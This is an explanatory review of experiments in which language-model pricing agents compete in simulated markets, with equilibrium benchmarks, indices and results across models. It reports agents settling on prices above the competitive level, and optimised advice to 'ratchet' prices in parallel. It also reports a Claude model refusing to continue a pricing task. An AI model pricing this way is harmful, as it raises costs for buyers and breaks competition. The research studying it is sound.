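# Price collusion by language-model agents in simulated markets

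## What is collusion without an agreement, and how is it measured?

Price collusion means that competing sellers hold prices above the level that competition would produce. In its familiar form, the sellers talk to each other and agree on a price, which antitrust law usually bans. Sellers can also collude without communicating or making an agreement. If each expects a price cut to set off a price war, nobody cuts, and prices stay high.

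Economists developed the theory of silent collusion with human managers in mind, but firms increasingly leave pricing to software. Some of the newest pricing programs run on large language models, systems such as ChatGPT that take in text and return text. A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts such a model for a price, giving it instructions, past results and its own earlier notes. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of these agents into a simulated market and told each one to maximise its firm's long-run profit. Prices settled above the competitive level, although the instructions never suggested collusion. Judging such a result requires knowing where the competitive level lies, what could keep prices above it, and which of the possible causes count as collusion.

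### The market

In a Bertrand market, described by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand in 1883, sellers choose prices and buyers respond. If the products are identical, every buyer goes to the cheaper seller, and two sellers with the same cost undercut each other until the price equals that cost. Most real products differ a little, in brand or convenience, so a slightly more expensive seller keeps some of its customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used a market with differentiated products to study Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method. Fish and colleagues then used the same kind of market to study language models.

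The market runs in periods. In each period the two sellers post prices at the same moment, buyers respond, and each seller then sees both prices and its own sales and profit. The next period brings the same sellers and the same demand. The logit formula, a standard model of how people choose among a few options, gives the first seller's sales, and its profit follows:

$$q_1 = 100\cdot\frac{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}, \qquad \pi_1=(p_1-c)\,q_1$$

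Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices, $a=2$ is the quality of each product and $c=1$ is the cost of one unit. The parameter $\mu=0.25$ measures product differentiation, and the closer it is to zero, the more alike the products seem to buyers. The appeal of buying nothing is $a_0=0$, which makes the last term in the denominator equal to 1. Fish and colleagues added the factor of 100 because they thought "80.4 units sold" was more natural input for a language model than "0.804 units". Demand is then as if 100 potential buyers each chose one of the two products or bought nothing.

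Suppose both sellers charge 1.70. Each exponent is (2 − 1.70)/0.25 = 1.2, and $e^{1.2}$ is about 3.32. Each seller's share of the buyers is 3.32/(3.32 + 3.32 + 1), or 0.435. Each seller therefore sells 43.5 units at a margin of 0.70 and earns 30.4. The remaining 13 buyers buy nothing.

Is 30.4 a lot? That depends on two benchmarks. The competitive price, or Nash price, is the price at which neither seller can raise its profit in a single period by changing its own price alone. A seller that charges slightly more earns a little extra on every unit it still sells and loses its margin on the buyers who leave. With logit demand these effects balance when

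$$(p-c)(1-s)=\mu$$

where $s$ is the seller's share of all potential buyers. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use this condition to compute what a seller would do if it cared only about the current period. When both sellers satisfy it at once the price is 1.473, each sells 47.1 units, and each earns 22.3.

The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit, as if one owner controlled them both. That owner loses profit when a buyer buys neither product, but not when a buyer switches from one to the other. The condition becomes $(p-c)(1-2s)=\mu$, and the price rises to 1.925. Each product now sells 36.5 units and earns a profit of 33.75. Buyers pay about 31% more than under competition, and the share who buy nothing rises from 6% to 27%.

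### Two scales for the outcome

Experiments differ in their currency units and in the number of sellers, so researchers usually place results on a scale between the two benchmarks. Write $p^N$ and $\pi^N$ for the competitive price and profit, $p^M$ and $\pi^M$ for the monopoly ones, and $\bar p$ and $\bar\pi$ for the averages that the sellers actually reach:

$$\text{price index}=\frac{\bar p-p^N}{p^M-p^N}, \qquad \text{profit index}=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

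The price index and the profit index are both 0 under competition and 1 at the monopoly outcome. For the pair that charges 1.70, the price index is (1.70 − 1.473)/(1.925 − 1.473) = 0.50, and the profit index is (30.4 − 22.3)/(33.75 − 22.3) = 0.71.

| Both sellers charge | Units per seller | Profit per seller | Price index | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 47.1 | 22.3 | 0 | 0 |
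| 1.70 | 43.5 | 30.4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 36.5 | 33.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.00 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1.17 | 0.96 |
| 2.40 | 14.4 | 20.1 | 2.05 | −0.19 |

The price and profit indices do not rise in proportion. Profit changes little near the monopoly price, so sellers who raise prices halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level already collect most of the extra profit. Above the monopoly price, the price index keeps rising while profit falls. At 2.40, so many customers buy nothing that the sellers earn less than they would by competing, and the profit index turns negative. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, reports both indices because a negative profit index can come from prices below the competitive level or far above it, which are opposite situations for buyers.

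Fish and colleagues multiply all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, since a language model may treat 1.5 and 15 differently even when the economics is the same. The benchmarks scale by the same factor, so sellers that respond to the market itself should have the same index in every run. A seller that always adds half a unit to its cost will have a lower index at larger scales, because its price is close to the competitive price in the original currency but far below it when every amount is ten times larger.

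### Why a high price can last

At the monopoly price, each seller has a reason to undercut the other. If its rival stays at 1.925, a seller earns the most in that period by charging about 1.66. It then sells 62 units and earns 41.2 instead of 33.75, while its rival's profit falls to 20.1, less than it would earn under open competition. If the market opened only once, both sellers would expect this and neither would charge the monopoly price.

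When sellers set prices repeatedly, a rival can respond to a price cut. In the simplest scheme, which goes back to the economist James Friedman, the rival charges the high price until anyone cuts, then charges the competitive price forever. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) takes this scheme as its starting point. A seller facing such a rival has to weigh the extra profit from undercutting for one period against the profit it would lose in all later periods. The comparison depends on the seller's discount factor $\delta$, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. With an interest rate $R$ per period, $\delta=1/(1+R)$.

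Sticking to the monopoly price yields $\pi^M$ in every period, worth $\pi^M/(1-\delta)$ in total. Cheating yields the deviation profit $\pi^D$ once and the competitive profit from then on. Cheating does not pay if

$$\frac{\pi^M}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;\pi^D+\frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying by $1-\delta$ and solving for $\delta$ gives the critical discount factor:

$$\delta\;\ge\;\delta^*=\frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{\pi^D-\pi^N}=\frac{41.17-33.75}{41.17-22.29}\approx 0.39$$

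Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 40% for the same market. This is low, because a seller would have to discount the next period at an interest rate above 150% before cheating became attractive, and a period in online retail may last a day or less. At the discount factor of 0.95 that they use, the cheater gains 7.4 now and, if punishment is permanent, loses future profits worth about 218. Much less punishment would deter cheating, since a single period at the competitive price costs the cheater 11.5, or 10.9 after discounting, which already exceeds the gain.

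The threshold varies with the market. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues derive a value of 1/2 for two sellers of identical goods in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003), a report for the European Commission. A seller that cheats in that market takes all the sales and doubles its profit, so the temptation is greater, but the punishment is also harsher because competition leaves no profit. Collusion is harder with more sellers. In Lee's version of the logit market with four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.56.

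A threat also has to be believable. Ivaldi and colleagues say retaliation is effective only if the cheater loses enough profit to deter cheating and the other sellers still find it in their own interest to retaliate after the cheating. A return to the competitive price meets the second condition because, when every seller charges that price, none can earn more by changing its own. A price war below the competitive level also hurts the sellers doing the punishing, so they need a further reason to take part. Dilip Abreu, another economist, proposed that they take part because any seller that doesn't is punished next.

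When the discount factor is above the threshold, charging the monopoly price can be an equilibrium, but so can charging the competitive price in every period, and so can many outcomes in between. The theory therefore does not predict that sellers will collude. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that it offers little help in determining which equilibrium a given industry will reach. This is the main reason for running experiments.

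### What counts as collusion

Explicit collusion is easier to define than collusion without an agreement. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion (2025)* reserves the term for anti-competitive conduct that rests on explicit agreements, though what a court will accept as an agreement is a difficult legal question.

Tacit collusion needs no communication. High prices last because each seller expects its rivals to punish a price cut, as in the calculation above. Ivaldi and colleagues remark that lawyers might do better to call it "tacit coordination", since it need not involve collusion in the legal sense. Many economists follow Joseph Harrington in defining collusion by a scheme of reward and punishment, and Calvano and colleagues adopt that standard. The standard is demanding because a rival that lowers its price after a cut has not necessarily punished anyone. A seller that cares only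 about the current period also follows its competitor part of the way down. Tran and Yu calculate that in the logit market such a seller lowers its price by 0.36 to 0.44 for each unit of the rival's cut, as long as prices lie between the two benchmarks. To count as punishment, the response has to be larger than that and leave the cheater worse off.

Autonomous algorithmic collusion is a much broader idea. Ibrahim Abada, Harrington, Xavier Lambin and Janusz Meylahn thought it was too early for a precise definition and loosely defined it as learning algorithms producing supra-competitive outcomes (those above the competitive benchmark) without any human having designed them to do so. Fish and colleagues use "collusion" in this sense, as does *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, a study of simpler learning methods. That study also cites the best argument for this usage,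 which is that high prices harm buyers whatever rule inside the software produced them.

The broad definition includes cases that look very little like a cartel. For example, two sellers might both follow the rule "charge twice the cost". They post 2.00 and earn a profit index of 0.96, nearly the full monopoly profit. Yet neither watches the other, and either could raise its profit from 33.3 to 43.7 by cutting its price to 1.69, for as long as its rival kept to the rule. This is a high-price default, meaning a high price that comes from a fixed rule, a round number or a misreading of the market, with no threat of punishment behind it. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion (2024)* presents a formal model in which two pricing algorithms repeatedly generate prices at the collusive level, even though the model rules out every channel for explicit or implicit collusion.

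Sometimes only one seller departs from competition. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (Hartline, 2026) discusses a market where one seller sticks to a fixed pattern of prices and the other learns its best reply. Something similar can happen in the logit market. If one seller keeps its price at 1.55 whatever happens, its rival's best reply is about 1.51. The first seller then earns 23.3 and the second 25.6, both more than the competitive profit of 22.3. Hartline calls such an outcome non-competitive but not collusive, because collusion requires both parties to be complicit and the second seller has only competed.

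The choice of definition makes no difference to the harm to buyers at a given moment, but it matters a good deal for how long the harm would last. The pair that charges twice its cost can lose its high prices as soon as one seller experiments with a lower price, while a pair that punishes price cuts can keep its prices high despite such experiments. Calvano and colleagues add that firms would probably drop an algorithm that badly failed to optimise before it became a concern for an antitrust authority. That seems right for large, persistent losses, though a firm earning 96% of the extra profit available to a monopolist may not notice that anything is wrong. Tran and Yu point out that the remedies also differ, since software that sets prices based on a mistaken picture of its market needs a different correction from software that enforces a cartel.

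### How a language-model agent sets a price

The agents in these experiments follow the same simple loop. At the start of each period, the program assembles a prompt, the text that goes to the language model. In Fish and colleagues' design, the prompt first gives the agent's goal, then its unit cost and some wording that discourages prices above a ceiling. It then lists all sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, followed by the notes the model wrote one period earlier under the headings "plans" and "insights". The model replies with an explanation of its reasoning, new notes and a price. The program posts the price, calculates sales and profit from the demand formula, and adds the new figures to the record for the next period.

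The notes matter because a language model keeps no memory between calls and has only what is in the prompt. Any intention that spans several periods, including an intention to punish, must be recorded in the notes, or the model must work it out again from the price record. In a sample prompt that Lee prints, the previous plan is to hold a price of 2.10 and to match any rival's price below 2.00 within one round. Lee's agents see only the last 20 rounds and write a plan and an insight of up to 40 words each. Tran and Yu's agents see 30 periods and write a single note of up to 60 words.

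All three designs also hide the demand formula, so an agent can learn how buyers respond only by trying prices and reading the results, and it cannot compute the competitive or monopoly price directly. Fish and colleagues do not tell their agents that the competitor is a computer program, and the agents can communicate only through the prices they post. Lee tells the agents that the game will last an unknown number of rounds. A known final round would weaken the threat of punishment, because no one could retaliate against a price cut made in that round.

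Language models generate text partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point can end at different prices. Experimenters therefore repeat each market many times and measure only the later periods, after the early searching is over. Fish and colleagues, for example, average the last 50 of 300 periods. Unlike in a real market, an experimenter can also stop the simulation at any period, copy its entire state, change one agent's price or notes in the copy, and let both versions continue.

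## Do language-model agents price above the competitive level without being told to?

An agent may set a high price because it is bad at pricing, so Fish and colleagues first tested whether their candidate models could find the most profitable price for one product, with no rival, over 300 periods. That price is about 1.80, a little below the monopoly price for two products.

The test covered five models, with three runs each: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude 2.1 and Claude Instant from Anthropic, and Llama 2 Chat 13B from Meta. A run counted as a success if, over its last 100 periods, the 10th and 90th percentiles of the agent's prices both lay within 5% of the best price. Only GPT-4 succeeded, and it did so in all three runs. It came close to the best price within 100 periods, and after that it earned 99% of the possible profit in 96% of periods. Llama never kept to the required reply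 format. Claude Instant settled on a wrong price in all three runs. Claude 2.1 ended two of its runs by refusing to continue, explaining in one refusal that its advice "could potentially manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers". The main experiment therefore used only GPT-4.

The lone-seller market also showed that an agent depends on its written notes. In a further test, GPT-4 found the best price in all 12 runs when it kept its plans and insights. When the experimenters erased both after every period, it succeeded in only 6 of 12, although the prompt still contained the full price record. Erasing only the insights made no difference, and erasing only the plans reduced the successes to 11. The agent kept writing notes in every version, so it could still reason before choosing a price even when its earlier notes were erased.

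### Two sellers

Fish and colleagues ran the main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024. The agents were given data from the last 100 periods and their own notes, but not the demand formula. The prompt set a price ceiling of about 4.50, or 2.34 times the monopoly price, and described it as the most that any customer would pay. This ceiling was too high to have held prices down, but it might have raised them slightly if the model treated it as a hint about what customers would accept.

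Both versions of the instructions made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned retaliation, price wars or cooperation. One version, the "profit text", then repeated the profit goal. The other, the "undercutting text", added that a seller with the lower price usually sells more. Each text was used in 21 runs of 300 periods, seven at each of the three currency scales.

Over the last 50 periods, prices and profits were above the competitive level under both texts. With the undercutting text, which explicitly reminded agents of the benefits of undercutting, the average price was 1.689, 15% above the competitive price, and the average profit was 28.6. The corresponding price index is 0.48 and the profit index is 0.55. The profit text led to even higher prices, which exceeded the monopoly price in some runs, and to profits close to the monopoly level.

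Fish and colleagues also tested whether the result holds when demand is noisy. They drew the appeal of buying nothing at random from −0.05, 0 and 0.05 in each period, and warned the agents that market conditions keep changing. Prices and profits stayed above the competitive level under both prompts. The test was mild, however, because if both sellers charge 1.70, the noise moves each one's sales only between 42.2 and 44.5 units. The agents could also see their rival's past prices, whereas noise threatens collusion mainly when sellers must guess from their own sales whether a rival has cheated.

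A second check raised the quality of one product from 2 to 2.75, with 12 runs for each text. Competition alone would then produce prices of about 1.34 for the ordinary product and 1.86 for the better one. The better product sold at a higher price, as it would under competition, but both sellers also charged more than their own competitive price and earned more than their own competitive profit.

### The repeat with GPT-5.2

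In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. They set its reasoning effort to "high", so it reasoned at length before each answer. They used only the profit text, again with 21 runs of 300 periods. The table compares the results with the GPT-4 figures for the undercutting text.

| | Price | Price index | Profit per seller | Profit index |
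|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 0 | 22.29 | 0 |
| GPT-4, undercutting text, mean | 1.689 | 0.48 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, undercutting text, median | 1.663 | 0.42 | 28.36 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2, profit text, mean | 1.79 | 0.70 | 27.19 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2, profit text, median | 1.72 | 0.55 | 29.19 | 0.60 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 1 | 33.75 | 1 |

Fish and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's average price and profit as about halfway between the competitive and monopoly benchmarks. That fits the medians reasonably well but the means less so, since the mean price is 70% of the way to the monopoly level and the mean profit only 43%. Two sellers who both held a price of 1.79 would earn 32.5 each, a profit index of 0.89, so these agents missed out on a good deal of profit.

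A few runs may have ended far above the monopoly price, where profit falls again. This would also explain why the mean price is above the median price while the mean profit is below the median profit. Or the two sellers may have charged different prices. At 1.60 and 2.00, they would earn 28.6 on average, compared with 32.7 if both charged 1.80. The averages are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and both may be true.

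GPT-5.2 priced well above the competitive level, by about 17% at the median and about 22% at the mean. The median is probably the better guide to a typical run, but the mean matters more for buyers as a group, because they also pay the extreme prices. GPT-5.2 was less successful than GPT-4 at turning high prices into profit, since GPT-4 had come close to the monopoly profit with the same text.

### Seven more models

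The follow-up in *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) covers models from three companies and uses the same market but a different kind of agent. The model calls tools (small functions) to fetch past results, read and write notes, and set its price, rather than receiving everything in one long prompt. Its task is to maximise its own profit.

The score is the price index over the last 50 of 300 periods, averaged over 21 runs (12 for GPT-4.1). Any run below the competitive price counts as 0, and any run above the monopoly price counts as 1. Each model also had three runs as the only seller.

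| Model | Average score | Lone-seller runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.14 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 3 of 3 |

Within each company's range, the newer model scored lower. GPT-5's score corresponds to a price of about 1.49, which is effectively the competitive price. Runs below the competitive price count as 0, so agents whose prices scattered evenly around it would still score slightly above 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is harder to interpret, because a model that cannot find the best price alone may also miss the competitive price when it has a rival.

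GPT-5.2 does not fit this table's pattern of better models competing harder. Fish, Shephard and colleagues note the discrepancy and point out that GPT-5 ran at its default reasoning effort and in a different agent design. The model version also changed, so the gap between 0.04 and 0.70 cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

Results from outside the original group are also mixed. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the original design with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit text, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, while the average price with the undercutting text was below it.

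### What the agent sees

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested how much the design of the agent can matter when the model stays the same. They rebuilt the original agent around Google's Gemini 3 Flash, gave it the profit text, and let pairs of identical agents compete for 300 periods. In five runs, the price index over the last 100 periods averaged 0.97, almost exactly the monopoly price, and never fell below 0.92. They then changed parts of the design and ran each version five times.

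| Change to the agent | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Chooses from a list of 21 prices | 1.09 |
| Gives probabilities for the 21 prices, and the program draws one | 1.07 |
| Chooses from the list and sees only 5 past periods | 1.13 |
| Does not see the rival's price | 0.56 |
| Sees a summary instead of the period-by-period record | 0.53 |
| Sees a summary and not the rival's price | 0.31 |
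| As above, but gives probabilities and decides once every 50 periods | 0.14 |

The form of the answer had little effect on prices. (The values above 1 come from a cautious choice of benchmarks for the 21-price list and do not mean that prices exceeded the monopoly level.) Prices depended much more on the information the agent had about the market. A period-by-period record shows that the agent cut its price and the rival then followed. A summary with one row for each price the agent has tried, giving average sales, average profit and similar figures, largely hides that sequence and shows which of the agent's own prices were most profitable. Shortening the record to five periods did not lower prices, because five periods are enough to see a rival respond.

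The agents' notes changed in the same direction. Bichler and colleagues used keywords to find notes that discussed the rival, such as its likely reactions, price wars or undercutting. This language appeared in 98% of the unmodified agents' notes, but in 3% to 6% of the notes from agents that chose from the list, saw only a summary and did not see the rival's price.

Each version had only five runs, and the evidence is stronger for the summary than for hiding the rival's price. With the summary, every run fell below the range of the unmodified agents. With the rival's price hidden, the runs spread from about 0.25 to 0.93, so the highest matched the original design. No version reached the competitive price on average. These two features also don't obviously explain the low GPT-5 score in *EconEvals*, because the agents there could see the rival's price too.

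Bichler and colleagues also tried a market in which high prices should be much harder to sustain. The two products were identical and cost 0.10 per unit to make. Each of 1,000 buyers would pay up to 0.36 and always chose the cheaper seller. If both sellers charged the same high price, either could almost double its profit by undercutting the other very slightly. Agents with the original design still charged about 0.33, which is 88% of the way from cost to the most buyers would pay. Buyers kept only 15% of the available surplus, the difference between what they would have paid and what the goods cost to make.

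Two other designs, which worked from summaries of their own results and issued probabilities every 25 or 50 periods, drove prices down to the lowest on the list, leaving buyers with 95% of the surplus. The high prices do not seem to be specific to Gemini. In a single run with two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the market price ended at 0.29, although the agents kept undercutting the high price and then restoring it.

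These results show that language-model agents can price near the monopoly level even where the incentive to undercut is strongest. But the same model, with the same goal of long-run profit, can price near the competitive level when its operator gives it different data. Bichler and colleagues use the term "price regimes" rather than "algorithmic collusion" because the latter has a legal meaning.

### An experiment in which prices fell

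The clearest contrary result comes from *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, a blog post from the consultancy Keystone by Bagaria, Wai and colleagues. They put pairs of GPT-4o agents and pairs of agents running o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, into the original market for 3,000 periods instead of 300, with eight runs per model. Prices started high, drifted down and in most runs settled at the competitive level. The o3-mini agents took 500 to 700 periods to reach it. The GPT-4o agents took longer, and in some runs they had not reached it after 3,000 periods.

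Keystone advises companies, including on competition matters, and a finding that pricing agents compete is convenient for firms that sell or use them. This doesn't justify dismissing the experiment, but it makes access to the underlying data more important, and the post shows its price paths only as charts. The post also reports a 33% success rate for GPT-4o in a lone-seller test, which is impossible with the eight runs it describes. Bagaria and colleagues call their results small in scale.

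The wording of the instructions cannot explain the gap, because Keystone used the profit text, which had produced the highest prices with GPT-4. Bagaria and colleagues suggest two other causes, newer models and longer runs. They argue that a smarter agent reacts faster to its rival and so reaches the competitive price sooner. The *EconEvals* scores offer some support for this, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are newer than either of Keystone's models and both priced high. GPT-4o's weak performance as a lone seller might cast doubt on its results with a rival, but o3-mini found the best price in every lone-seller run and still competed when it had a rival.

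The length of the runs seems the more promising explanation. o3-mini's prices were still above the competitive level after 300 periods, so Fish and colleagues may have measured prices that were still falling. This would also reconcile the two results for GPT-4o, which had an average score of 0.71 after 300 periods in *EconEvals* and whose prices fell slowly in Keystone's runs.

There are reasons to doubt that prices would decline later, however. GPT-4 needed fewer than 100 periods to find the best price on its own, so it was not generally a slow learner. The prompt also holds only the last 100 periods, so an agent in period 3,000 has no more price history than one in period 300. A late decline would have to come from the notes or from occasional price cuts that the rival matched and neither seller reversed.

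Bichler and colleagues ran some markets for 15,000 periods, and prices stayed at the monopoly level in two versions that kept the full record and the rival's price. But those agents decided only once every 50 periods, so each made 300 decisions, a tenth as many as Keystone's. A direct test would have GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash make 3,000 decisions.

Even if high prices do wear off, how long that takes matters to buyers. The 500 to 700 periods that o3-mini took would last less than a month if sellers set prices hourly, but between 16 months and two years if they set them daily.

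## How does the wording of the instructions change prices?

The profit text and the undercutting text that Fish and colleagues gave to GPT-4 differ only in the last lines of their opening paragraph. In both, they ask the agent to explore many pricing strategies. In the profit text, they then repeat the profit goal and warn the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the undercutting text, they drop the warning and allow "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data. They add that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold", and ask the agent to settle on a strategy only when it is confident that nothing earns more.

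Fish and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the higher prices with the profit text. They compared one seller from each run, because two sellers in the same market react to each other and are not independent observations. If the wording made no difference, a price gap this large would appear less than once in 100,000 repetitions of the experiment. The evidence for the profit gap is weaker, since a gap that large would appear by chance less than once in 20 repetitions. The price gap remained when demand was noisy. It was in the same direction when one product was better than the other, but with 12 runs per text that result was only marginally significant.

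### Knowledge or emphasis?

The undercutting text includes the fact that pricing below a competitor typically sells more, which the profit text leaves out. This could matter, because the economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had found that Q-learning agents can behave quite differently when given the information that demand falls as price rises. Fish and colleagues therefore set up new agents with each text, gave them no price record or notes, and asked whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more. Both kinds of agent answered "Yes" in all 20 attempts.

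So ignorance does not explain the higher prices, but what the instructions emphasize still might. An agent that answers a direct question correctly may not use that knowledge when it chooses a price, and the undercutting text reminds it in every period.

The agents' written plans fit this explanation. Fish and colleagues sorted about 88,000 sentences from the plans into 20 groups by meaning. Plans to keep undercutting the competitor were the most typical under the undercutting text, while plans to keep prices within a range that had been profitable were the most typical under the profit text. A separate test, in which they swapped sentences into the notes, suggests that such plans do affect prices. The warning in the profit text does not literally rule out undercutting, since a price cut undermines profit only if the rival follows. The warning should therefore matter most to an agent that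 already expects a price war.

It is harder to say which phrase affects prices, because the two texts differ in several ways. Fish and colleagues also report no two-seller runs with the shared opening alone, so the profit text may raise prices, the undercutting text may lower them, or both. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) provides the closest thing to a neutral baseline, though with a different model. A small DeepSeek model with a simple instruction to maximise profit charged 1.669 on average in the same market, close to GPT-4's 1.689 with the undercutting text.

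*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reuses both texts with GPT-4o agents in three runs of 300 rounds. It labels the texts "Collusive" and "Competitive", which is misleading because the profit text contains no request to collude, and with GPT-4 even the "Competitive" text led to prices above the competitive level.

### The same texts with other models

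Garra found the same gap with DeepSeek-V3.1, again far too large to be chance. In the runs that used the original currency scale, seven per text, the average price was 1.730 with the profit text (a price index of 0.57) and 1.398 with the undercutting text (an index of −0.17). All seven profit-text runs ended above the competitive price, compared with two of the seven undercutting-text runs.

The undercutting text was therefore a poor instruction for the firms that used it. Two sellers that both charge 1.398 earn about 19.0 each, compared with 22.3 under open competition. In the notes that Garra's agents wrote, language about cooperative pricing, stability and mutual optimisation was almost nine times as common with the profit text as with the undercutting text. Notes written with the undercutting text focused more on testing prices and maintaining sales volume.

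The wording has moved prices in the same direction in both models, but price levels have differed. A regulator who read only the undercutting text could not have predicted whether prices would be above or below the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues make the same point about the profit text, which led to near-monopoly prices or much lower ones depending on what else the agent could see. They conclude that auditing such agents takes more than examining their prompts and the underlying model.

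Competing firms may also write different instructions. Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets in which one seller had the profit text and the other had the undercutting text. Both priced above the competitive level. The seller with the profit text charged more than its rival but earned less, and its price was lower than when both sellers had the profit text. A firm would not necessarily gain by switching to the undercutting text, because it would give up the near-monopoly profit that two sellers earn when both have the profit text.

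### Telling agents to prefer earlier profit

A seller that cares little about the future has little reason to fear punishment, so an instruction to value early profit might lower prices. At Joseph Harrington's suggestion, Fish and colleagues changed only the goal in the undercutting text. They told the agent to maximise profit "over many periods" while recognising that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later".

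Over 12 runs with this discounting text, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 for the undercutting text. Average profit was 28.3, compared with 28.6. Fish and colleagues take the similarity as further evidence that high prices are robust.

The theory of repeated games, however, does not clearly predict a fall. The new wording is true of any discount factor below 1, including the 0.95 that economists often use for patient sellers. Suppose both sellers charge 1.69 and would return to the competitive price forever after a cut. Each earns 30.1 per period. A seller that undercuts does best at about 1.57, where it earns 31.7 once and 22.3 in every later period. The critical discount factor is

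$$\delta^*=\frac{31.7-30.1}{31.7-22.3}\approx 0.17$$

A seller could value next period's profit at only a fifth of today's and still have reason to hold the price. An agent that followed the discounting instructions perfectly might therefore not change its price, so the result is weak evidence that agents ignore such instructions.

The wording did change the notes. A randomly chosen set of plans was 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars, and 1.8 times as likely to express concern about them, if it was written under the discounting text rather than the undercutting text. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, led the model to "think" about it more. They compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's finding that people who try to suppress a thought often have it more. If so, greater concern about price wars may have cancelled out the effect of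 impatience. Alternatively, neither may have had much effect, and 12 runs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave the discount factor as a number instead. They told agents built on a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 to maximise discounted profit with a factor of either 0.95 or 0. A factor of 0 makes future profit worthless, so theory predicts the competitive price. Pairs with a factor of 0 settled at that price, while pairs with a factor of 0.95 settled 22% above it. Keppo and colleagues then repeated the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

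| How the prompt describes the future | Model | Runs | Average price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run profit (undercutting text) | GPT-4 | 21 | 1.689 | 0.48 |
| Earlier profit preferred (discounting text) | GPT-4 | 12 | 1.685 | 0.47 |
| Discount factor 0.95 | DeepSeek-R1 32B | 10 | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| Discount factor 0 | DeepSeek-R1 32B | 10 | 1.47 | 0 |
| Discount factor 0.95 | GPT-5-mini | 5 | 2.31 | 1.86 |
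| Discount factor 0 | GPT-5-mini | 5 | 1.05 | −0.94 |

GPT-5-mini's prices moved in the predicted direction but went far past both benchmarks. Two sellers at 1.05 earn about a tenth of what they would earn at the competitive price. At the patient pairs' high price of 2.31, each seller earns 23.9, barely more than under competition. For GPT-5-mini, the number seems to have worked as a cue to price high or low rather than as an input to a calculation, though five runs per condition is weak evidence.

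The stated factor had a larger effect than the verbal hint, but it was also a much stronger instruction. Changing the factor from 0.95 to 0 makes future profits worthless, whereas the discounting text still tells the agent to seek profit over many periods. The models and the rest of the prompts also differed. A fairer comparison would give one agent a series of factors, such as 0.95, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. By the calculation above, agents can sustain the full monopoly price at 0.5, but not even 1.69 at 0.1. An agent that reasons about punishment should therefore change its price little at the first step and a lot at the later ones, while an agent that treats a lower number as a hint to charge less might cut its price at every step.

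### Instructions that a model rewrites for profit

Firms can have a language model refine their agents' instructions. In this method, called prompt optimisation, the model revises the instructions based on the results of earlier runs. Tian (2026), at the AI company Sakana AI, applied it to pairs of GPT-5.2 sellers in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*.

The agents began with a standard prompt to maximise profit and explore a wide range of prices, with an empty space for extra advice. In each round of optimisation, they competed for 30 periods in each of four markets with different demand. A language model then went through the sellers' records one at a time, revising the advice after each. Tian repeated the process three times. Tian required the advice to be general, with no specific prices or profit figures, and forbade the model from using it to pass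 secret messages.

Both sellers always received the same advice, and the stated aim of the revisions was to maximise combined profit. Collusion is less surprising in this setup, which is closer to one consultant advising two competitors than to two firms each tuning their own software.

After one round, the advice was to focus on the gap to competitors' prices rather than on absolute prices. The next version added that when competitors' prices drift upward, the agent should "ratchet" its own price upward and keep a stable relative discount or premium. By the third round, the advice was also to avoid ties, avoid being the most expensive seller, and stop testing higher prices after a couple of weak results. Tian interprets the stable discounts as a way for prices to rise in parallel, and avoiding ties as a way to reduce conflict.

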